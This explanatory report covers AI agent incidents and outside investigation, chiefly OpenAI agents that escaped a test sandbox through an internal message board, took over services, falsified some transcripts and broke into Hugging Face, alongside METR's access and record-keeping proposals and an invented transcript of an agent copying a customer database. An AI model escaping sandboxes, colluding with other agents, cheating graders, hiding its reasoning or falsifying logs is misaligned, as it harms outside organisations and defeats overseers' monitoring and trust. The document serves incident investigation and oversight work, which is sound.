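# What AI developers disclose after autonomous agent incidents, and how outside evaluators get access to transcripts and models

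## Agent incidents, transcripts and outside evaluators

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. An agent incident occurs when an agent takes harmful or unauthorised actions that its developer did not intend. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each said that their agents had broken into real outside systems during tests. After such an incident, the developer has most of the evidence: the records of what the agent did, the model itself, and the staff who know how the test worked. Outsiders' knowledge of the incident depends largely on what the developer publishes and whom it allows to examine that evidence.

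*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, as any event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. This includes cases where an agent obeys instructions that a criminal has hidden in an email. In the 2026 cases, no outsider was steering the agent, which is why so much of the argument about them concerns the model's own behaviour.

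### How a test can reach real systems

The model in an agent only produces text. Surrounding code, called scaffolding, gives the model instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results for the next step. An agent with a command line and a network connection can therefore do roughly what a person at the same keyboard could do.

For that reason testers normally put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers with no route, or only a very narrow one, to the outside world. In a common security test, the capture-the-flag exercise, testers set up a practice system with a weakness and hide a piece of data, the flag, inside it. The agent has to break in and bring back the flag as proof. Testers may also switch off the safeguards that would stop the model from helping with an attack, to measure its full ability. A great deal then depends on the sandbox, because the agent has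 been told to hack and has few safeguards to stop it.

In 2026, AI agents reached real systems in different ways. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models entered real systems in three incidents because another company's test environment was misconfigured. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

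How an agent reached an outside system matters when judging its behavior. An agent that breaks out has defeated a restriction, but one in a misconfigured test may have had some reason to treat a stranger's server as part of the exercise. The investigator has to find out how good that reason was.

### What a transcript records

The main evidence on that point is the transcript, the record of one agent run. It contains the instructions, the tool calls (the commands the agent issued), the tool outputs (what came back) and sometimes the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). The following invented transcript is set in a capture-the-flag exercise on a network that someone has connected to the internet by mistake.

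1. The instructions tell the agent to find a flag on a practice server named Orchid. They add that every machine within reach is part of a simulation.
2. The agent issues a command to contact Orchid. The output shows no reply from Orchid, but a machine with a similar name answers from a public internet address.
3. The chain of thought reads: "Orchid seems to be down. This other server is probably the intended target."
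4. The agent logs in to the other server with a common default password. The output lists the server's files, among them customer invoices dated this week.
5. The chain of thought reads: "The invoices look real, but this is a simulation, so I should keep searching for the flag." The agent then copies the customer database.

The instructions show what the agent had permission to do. They named one server, so the login at step 4 went beyond the task, but they also contained a false assurance that nothing was real. They don't show why the tester wrote that assurance or how the network was left open.

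An investigator learns from the tool calls what the agent attempted and in what order, and from the outputs what information it had at each point. In this case, the outputs show that the agent received the current dates on the invoices before it copied anything. Neither the calls nor the outputs cover events the agent couldn't observe. Only the owner's logs can show whether the copying set off an alarm, or whether a human intruder had used the same password a month earlier. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers also keep details of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, since some of this never appears in the agent's log.

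Transcripts can also be inaccurate. In the Hugging Face case, some agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found successful falsification of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all of it on a small scale.

The chain of thought is the most revealing part of a transcript but also the least reliable. Without it, an agent that overlooked the invoices would be indistinguishable from one that noticed them and carried on, because both would leave the same list of commands. But Ezell and colleagues point out that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. They also cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating, and the models learned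 to hide the behaviour. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes the chain of thought as a tool that may prove fragile. The remark about a simulation at step 5 could therefore be the reason for the copying or an excuse that had no influence on it.

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into system factors (training and design), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information available) and cognitive errors (flaws in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, decided or acted). The invented transcript is good evidence of contextual factors (a dead server, an open network and a misleading instruction). It also suggests that the agent made a cognitive error by discounting the dates. It offers almost no evidence about training. Five steps from one run would not show, for example,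 whether earlier training had rewarded the model for continuing whenever a target failed to respond.

### The evaluators

An outside evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer, that tests models or investigates incidents. The one that appears most often in the 2026 cases is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR relies mainly on donations, but accepts none from employees of frontier AI companies and no payment from those companies for its assessments.

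METR does accept free use of AI developers' models. During the OpenAI investigation, Wijk and colleagues used an estimated $400,000 of free credits. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several developers provide free access for research even when no evaluation is under way. The money is probably a smaller concern than access to unreleased models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to an August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates*, so it could presumably pay for credits on that scale. But donors can't buy it access to an unreleased model, which depends on the goodwill of the companies METR assesses.

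Redwood Research is a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked on the OpenAI investigation with two METR staff members, under contract to METR. METR's staff page now lists Greenblatt too, so the two organisations are less separate than they might appear.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models and is one of METR's funders and partners. Its position in the 2026 cases is unusual because it evaluates other people's models and was also running the test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorisation.

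### Levels of access

What an evaluator can find out depends on what the developer lets it see and do.

| Access | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Published report | What happened, by the developer's account? |
| Selected transcripts | Did the reported behaviour occur in these runs, and how did it unfold? |
| All transcripts | How common was it, and what did the selection leave out? |
| Sampling access | Does the model do it again, and what change in the situation stops it? |
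| Staff interviews | How did people set up the test, and who noticed what, and when? |
| Training data | Did training include or reward similar behaviour? |

A developer that picks ten transcripts instead of sharing the complete set can give a wrong impression of how often a behaviour occurred, even if each one is a genuine example. Even a complete set includes only the dates, models and questions that the investigation may cover. The volume of transcripts is also an obstacle. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a fairly ordinary exercise in which nine models each attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. If half were that long, they would hold more than 30 million words. Investigators use other AI models for much of this kind of reading, and those models also make mistakes.

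Sampling access is permission to run a model and collect its outputs, without access to its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It lets an evaluator run experiments, which a transcript alone does not allow. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives an example in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly told to use one particular tool but disobeyed when that tool was corrupted. This could plausibly have been deliberate deception, but the behaviour disappeared once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

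The UK AI Security Institute applies the same principle in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its researchers change one feature of a situation at a time and measure how often the model does something unsanctioned. If a clearer instruction stops the behaviour, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation. If the behaviour becomes more frequent when the model's goal conflicts with its operators', the cause is more likely to be misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

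Evaluators can also use a method called resampling, in which they restart a model from a chosen point in a real transcript, often after editing the text. In the invented transcript, an investigator could delete the assurance about a simulation, repeatedly restart the model just before step 5 and count how often it still copied the database.

All of this depends on evaluators having access to the right model, because incidents can involve internal models that the public never gets to use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, itself an evaluator, wants outsiders to have the same access as employees. Some developers have already granted part of that access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report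 (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

Training data offers the most direct evidence of where an agent's behaviour came from. METR has proposed that investigators run classifiers over this data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Another model would check each training record against a question such as "does the agent leave its sandbox here?", and the investigators would count the matches. A more thorough but much more expensive method is to remove part of the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

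Developers have reasons to limit what they share, including the risk of leaks. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes four levels of sensitivity for the company data that METR handles. Hidden chains of thought are on the second-highest level. Details of training and of internal incidents are on the highest, so a full inquiry into an incident's causes needs the material that companies guard most closely. The post also reports that in May 2026, while attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally left a database open to exploitation. The database contained some outputs from non-public or otherwise sensitive models, but METR believes that the attackers never accessed them.

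### Whom a disclosure is for

A developer with an incident to report has three audiences, and they need different things at different speeds.

The affected organisation needs to know quickly which machines, accounts and passwords were involved, and at what times. It can learn later why the agent acted as it did. In the invented case, the owner of the server would want the time of the login and a list of the copied data the same day, to close the hole and warn customers.

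Police, security agencies and regulators have to decide whether to open a case, whether other organisations are in danger and whether the developer has met its legal duties. A company can give them confidential material that it would not publish. They may also start work without knowing what they are looking for. For example, The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were behind the intrusion.

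The public, including researchers and legislators, mainly wants to know why the agent acted as it did and whether it is likely to do so again. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that reliable facts about agents' observed behaviour are needed (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Developers withhold more from the public than from any other audience. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Readers must then trust the evaluator about material they cannot inspect.

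Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs and that developers keep the complete logs for investigators who ask for them. But public incident databases draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, and as of 2025 their entries did not include the activity logs an investigator would need to establish a cause.

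## How OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, and the other was a research model that only a few OpenAI staff worked with. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they exchanged messages through a shared OpenAI service, got online and, between July 11 and July 13, broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, attributes most of this to the research model. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

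The damage to customers seems to have been limited. According to Hugging Face's forensic timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related benchmark.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI released its account in pieces over five weeks, so the public learned of many events long after they happened. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The public learned of the events marked August 5 through a talk at the Black Hat security conference. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarise the talk.

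| Date (2026) | Event | First public account |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Agents write a first stray file to Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI runs for them | August 26 |
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and a message board grows from it | August 5 |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | August 5 |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | August 26 |
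| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue | August 26 |
| July 4–6 | Artifactory fails. OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of it, closes the hole and tells the software's maker | August 5 |
| July 8 | Agents rebuild the message board and get back online | August 5 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them | July 16 |
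| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes a disclosure and says it has told law enforcement | July 16 |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affects OpenAI's data | August 5 |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that are attacking its own systems | August 5 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face breach and informs Hugging Face | August 5 |
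| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | July 21 |

The June 27 alert was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the intrusion. The responders found that agents in an ExploitGym test were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test, and the technical report gives no reason for that advice. Eight days later, when Artifactory failed, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or see its significance. OpenAI repaired the service, and security tests resumed on July 7.

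When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by "an autonomous AI agent system" that could have used either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and its evidence also contained the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

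Reuters outlined this in late July, in a story carried by CTech (*OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*). CTech's version places Hugging Face's report to the FBI before OpenAI's warning but gives no date for it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but would not say what they were. OpenAI's own report later confirmed the main point, that OpenAI recognised its agents' role only after Hugging Face's post. One inaccuracy may have been the date of first contact, which Reuters put at around July 20 and OpenAI at July 17. A source also told Reuters that monitoring systems had become disconnected in earlier tests. OpenAI's August report does not describe this.

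### From the first post to the full report

OpenAI (2026) published its first account one day after making the connection, under the headline "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". In the post, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and acknowledged that both had run with reduced safeguards. It did not mention the message board, the compromise of Artifactory earlier in July or any other affected company.

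Hugging Face caught the attack on its systems, but a misleading sentence in OpenAI's post would lead readers to think OpenAI had caught it: "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." The alert that OpenAI received six days after the attack ended concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. In Straight Arrow's article *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins also criticized the post's tone, calling the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

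Hugging Face published the first detailed evidence, a forensic timeline, on July 27. It had recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, largely from logs on an outside server that the agents had used as a base. OpenAI contributed to the timeline, but Hugging Face did not depend on OpenAI for the record of the agents' actions. Hugging Face had no access to the agents' chains of thought, so it had to infer their motive, and it concluded that their goal was to steal the benchmark's solutions.

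On July 28, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. The update described the model, previously called "pre-release," as an "internal-only research prototype" that OpenAI had never intended to release. It also named Artifactory for the first time and said that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and "a few" more in other tests. OpenAI did not name the services, but Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) identifies one as Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, because a Modal executive came forward. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) says that Hugging Face then amended its own report to clarify that the agents had broken into a Modal customer's application, not Modal itself.

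OpenAI also said in the update that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face breach. That may be accurate for outside companies, but on July 19 the agents had also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, which the company had already begun to rebuild. The public learned about that a week later, at Black Hat.

The Black Hat talk dated the start of the incident to May, two months earlier than previously disclosed. Two OpenAI employees described the message board, the July outage, the attacks on OpenAI's own systems and the conversation that revealed the link to Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, points out that companies normally publish such information in a blog post or written report. OpenAI presented it in a talk because the conference organisers had asked for one. According to accounts of the talk, OpenAI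 discovered the message board in early July. The late-May sighting and the June 27 alert became public three weeks after the talk.

On August 26, OpenAI published the technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which were much more candid than earlier disclosures. Besides the missed warnings, the report describes how agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. It also says that in May, agents in an unrelated workload found six strangers' Hugging Face credentials online and used some of them to create a repository and run a program there. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

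In the report, OpenAI also looks for causes in training, where it found that models had sometimes been rewarded for cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit, which makes a model more likely to do the same again. Similar attempts became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. Another cause was the benchmark, ExploitGym. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

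In the August blog post, OpenAI also changed its explanation of the agents' motive. In July it had said that they wanted the solutions. It now wrote that most of them already had the right answers, obtained by cheating, and kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained those answers. The outside investigators came to a similar view. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. The technical report, published the same day, still describes agents who "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The two documents also differ on responsibility. OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have".

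Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists what was still missing. The most important omission is the prompt, the instructions that OpenAI gave the agents. Without it, readers can't judge how far the wording encouraged the agents to succeed by any means. Forlini also criticises the report for leaving out the agents' messages. The report does omit them, but the blog post contains about twenty short excerpts from messages and chains of thought. These excerpts show that some agents knew they were overstepping. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others saw the message board and refused to take part.

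However, OpenAI selected those excerpts and did not publish a complete transcript. It also did not explain part of the July 28 list. The August report describes Modal and a platform it calls "Organization 1", but does not identify the two services where agents had read-only access to an account.

### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI made most of its promises in late July, under pressure from researchers and other AI executives. On July 24 it said it would publish a technical report "for everyone", though Fortune (2026) noted that the company set no date.

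| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Publish a technical report (July 24) | Published on August 26 |
| Disclose the software flaws to the maker of Artifactory and help to fix them (July 21) | Done, according to OpenAI's report |
| Give Hugging Face access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity programme (July 21) | Done by July 28 |
| Notify the owners of other affected services (July 28) | The report mentions work with affected companies, but does not say when OpenAI told each one |
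| Take the findings to its internal safety group and its board's safety committee (July 28) | The report says both bodies have a role in reviewing the work, but gives none of their conclusions |
| Have METR and Redwood Research assess the models' behaviour and publish their terms, scope and findings (July 29) | They published a 91-page report on August 26, covering the events of July 7–13 |

OpenAI kept its main promises reasonably quickly. Its other promises are harder to check from outside. For example, a company can truthfully say that a committee reviewed its findings without revealing whether the committee objected.

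Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked for more than OpenAI promised. On July 25 he called for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked OpenAI to release redacted agent traces, which would have let outsiders study the agents' actions for themselves. Neither of OpenAI's August publications includes such traces or mentions the computing power.

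In the August documents, OpenAI says it now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. After the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim calls for some caution because OpenAI had tuned its monitors for the investigation to recognise exactly the behaviour seen in this incident, and it does not say whether the monitoring it tested included that tuning.

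OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but its explanation changed. On August 18 it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). It had separately concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a critical cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required a pause in that case. In its August 26 blog post, OpenAI presented the safeguards as a response to both the intrusion and the risk from Astra.

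### The deactivation of the research model

OpenAI said in its July 28 update that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model. It gave no explanation except that this came "following the incident". The August blog post lists quarantining the model's weights as a step in the incident response, which suggests that the purpose was containment. OpenAI has not said whether it mainly feared what the model might do next, the theft of the weights or something else.

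According to the technical report, OpenAI had shut down all known work with the model's family and locked the weights by July 23. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It then moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers had been using. On July 29, one day after the public announcement, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family that was still in light use.

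OpenAI did not say that it had deleted the model. The weights still exist, so investigators could in principle run the model again later, but only with OpenAI's permission. The report gives no comparable account of a second internal model, related to Astra, that used material left behind by the first agents to regain administrator access on July 19. GPT-5.6 Sol remained on sale. OpenAI stresses that the commercial version runs with safeguards that were off during the test.

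### How voluntary the disclosure was

OpenAI published far more than it apparently had to. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on July 23, cites the incident as an example, but even it might not have required a report. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill covers only certain serious events that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI also had legal reasons to say little. Schneier, a security expert, publicly asked why prosecutors were not charging the company under the US computer crime law. OpenAI still published the missed alerts and the evidence that its own training had rewarded similar behaviour. Hugging Face could not have found either in its logs.

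The opposing case is that none of this would have become public if Hugging Face had not noticed the intruder. OpenAI had known since July 5 that its agents had taken over an internal service, and had told the maker of the software but not the public. By the time OpenAI identified its own role, Hugging Face had announced the breach, reported it to law enforcement and collected evidence that pointed to OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Outside pressure continued through August. In the week of the technical report, the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

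The timeline supports only part of this argument. OpenAI would probably have discovered the breach anyway, because its own monitoring raised the July 19 alert and its staff then found the stolen credentials. It would have had to contact Hugging Face to cancel them. It is much less certain that the public would have heard about the breach. OpenAI's handling of the July 5 compromise suggests that it treated such events as internal security problems to fix and report to the supplier.

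## What outside investigators say they need

Before METR agreed to assess OpenAI's agents, its work examining AI companies mostly concerned what models might do in the future. It tested new models before release and reviewed developers' arguments that their models were safe. Neither job required it to explain a specific action that a model had already taken.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

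In the summer of 2025, Anthropic drafted a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to check the argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), from August 20 a small METR team could read the whole draft, including passages that Anthropic planned to remove from the public version, and question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also shared a draft review by one of its internal teams.

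METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on, including that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for reasoning about deception. To check for misrepresentation, METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it finished the review in October. That employee's account broadly matched the company's.

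Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction mattered because such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, which can make it look innocent. METR could not check everything with follow-up questions, and had to take Anthropic's estimates of the growth in computing power between models largely on trust.

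Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, and it made no changes. METR thought this arrangement reasonable because both sides understood that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions. METR also found Anthropic's redactions justified after considering, among other things, whether the hidden material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

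The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), came out in March and covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic let METR read the five passages it had withheld from the public and answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. Some answers had mixed effects on METR's confidence. For example, Anthropic privately disclosed that its test of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at such tasks than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

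METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in both reviews, but in the second it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It also criticised Anthropic for relying mainly on a small staff survey to show that the model's ability to work alone was limited.

Readers could see more of the review process in 2026 than in 2025. METR's 2025 review covered only Anthropic's final draft, and a footnote mentioned that an earlier version of the review had raised 23 issues, compared with 12 in the published one. In 2026, Anthropic again revised its report, but this time METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions. It recommended the earlier review, which recorded its opinion of the report as first received.

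### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed companies instead of individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

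The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Agents had escaped from sandboxes, given themselves extra privileges, invented results and tried to hide what they had done. The kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion had therefore been publicly documented at several companies two months earlier.

The four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements, but the companies still had considerable control over the report's contents. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could publish. A company could withdraw without METR telling the public, as long as it had not yet approved any of that information. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered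 them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without readers being told.

METR is unusually frank about how depending on the companies' goodwill affected its work. It challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. In a June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that its deep access had let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. But an investigator of a specific incident can hardly avoid unflattering claims, and a right to withdraw silently would be hard to defend once the public knows about the investigation.

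Investigators also work differently from reviewers. A reviewer checks whether the evidence supports a developer's claims, and if evidence is missing, the reviewer can say that the developer has not made its case. An investigator starts with something an agent did, and the developer may have no explanation for it or the wrong one. OpenAI changed its account of its agents' motive between July and August. Missing evidence is a bigger problem for an investigator because it may be what would explain the agent's behavior.

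Reviews depend on incident records. In 2025, METR told Anthropic that the company's statements about finding no concerning incidents would be more convincing if it put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and shared them with reviewers.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators in the OpenAI case, thinks much of the discussion about auditing AI companies is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. If that is right, a trusted evaluator's verdict is worth less than it seems, and outsiders need to see as much of the evidence as possible.

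### METR's proposal of July 28

A week after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, METR published "How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents". A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly.

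The Decoder describes the questions METR wants answered and the access it asks for. The table matches the two.

| Question | Access that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, in what conditions and with which safeguards? | Transcripts, the test environment and staff interviews |
| How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident, and did it try to deceive people? | Complete transcripts, including the chain of thought |
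| Did separate copies of a model collude? | Complete transcripts from every agent involved |
| Would the agent have done something worse in other circumstances? | Permission to run the model in similar situations |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly? | Searches of the training data, and ideally retraining experiments |
| Would the developer's planned fixes remove the cause? | Staff interviews and permission to run the model with the fixes in place |

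Whether an agent would have behaved worse given the chance is probably the hardest question to answer from records alone, because a transcript covers only the opportunities the agent had. OpenAI's agents copied data from Hugging Face, but their logs cannot show whether they would have destroyed data if that had seemed useful. To find out, an investigator would have to build a similar situation in which destroying data helped the agent, run the model many times and count how often it did so.

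The answers to the questions about training affect what a developer should do next. If a behaviour grew steadily over a training run, someone could have noticed it and stopped the run. If it appeared suddenly, the developer needs better checks on finished models as well. METR would also like retraining experiments, because a search of the training data can only show that the model was often rewarded for similar behaviour, and those rewards may not have caused the behaviour in question.

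METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It suggests narrower inquiries in the meantime to give the public and other affected parties the basic facts. The investigation at OpenAI, which took about four weeks, was closer to a narrower inquiry. METR (2026) lists the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's planned remedies among the subjects outside that investigation's scope.

The risk of publishing in two stages is that the first report will get most of the attention, and the developer may then have little reason to cooperate with a second. Agreement between the developer and the assessor on the second stage before the first begins would help. After the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR also called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to an assessor and to the public.

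### The records that developers need to keep

Investigators need developers to keep transcripts so that they can examine them after an incident. In August 2025, almost a year before METR's proposal, Ezell and colleagues set out in detail what developers should keep. They took their approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's error back through poor supervision to the airline's decisions.

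The three groups of causes (system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors) can be used as a checklist, and the Hugging Face intrusion had causes in each. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded cheating (a system factor), the benchmark contained tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved (a contextual factor), and the agents wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had obtained their answers (a cognitive error). A developer that looked only at the cognitive error might correct the agents' belief without changing the training.

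Ezell and colleagues separate what a developer should include in an incident report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks.

| Type of record | Include in the incident report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and its scaffolding, with times and identifiers |
| System documents | The exact model and version, links to public documentation and non-sensitive settings | Details of training and design, and a log of changes for each version |
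| Tool information | The tools and their versions, what they allow an agent to do and any login requirements | Each attempted action, how the agent got access, any errors and the state of the tool |

The change logs are useful because even the developer may not know which change caused a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem when combined.

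Deciding how long to keep these records is harder, because complete logs are expensive to store and contain private information. As of 2025, Anthropic stored users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to store nothing for some business customers. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period similar to Anthropic's, with extensions after an incident and longer storage where agents do riskier work, such as spending a user's money.

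A short default retention period could be a serious problem in a case like OpenAI's. Its agents began writing to the message board on May 12, but OpenAI did not connect them with Hugging Face until July 20. If a developer deleted its internal test logs after 30 days, investigators who started on July 20 would have no logs from the first five weeks of the message board.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, to show what outsiders cannot learn when records are missing. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices explained what had happened. But the notices did not include the model's reasoning, so outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a request from its user or had recognised them as malicious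 and obeyed anyway. They also could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

This framework and METR's proposal both cover transcripts and model access, but their priorities differ. Ezell and colleagues cover ordinary commercial incidents, including attacks by outsiders, and use "cognitive error" to mean a visible flaw, without assuming anything like a human mind. METR concentrates on the agent's motives and how they arose in training, and relies more on experiments, which are only possible if the developer has kept the right records.

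### Confusion or misalignment

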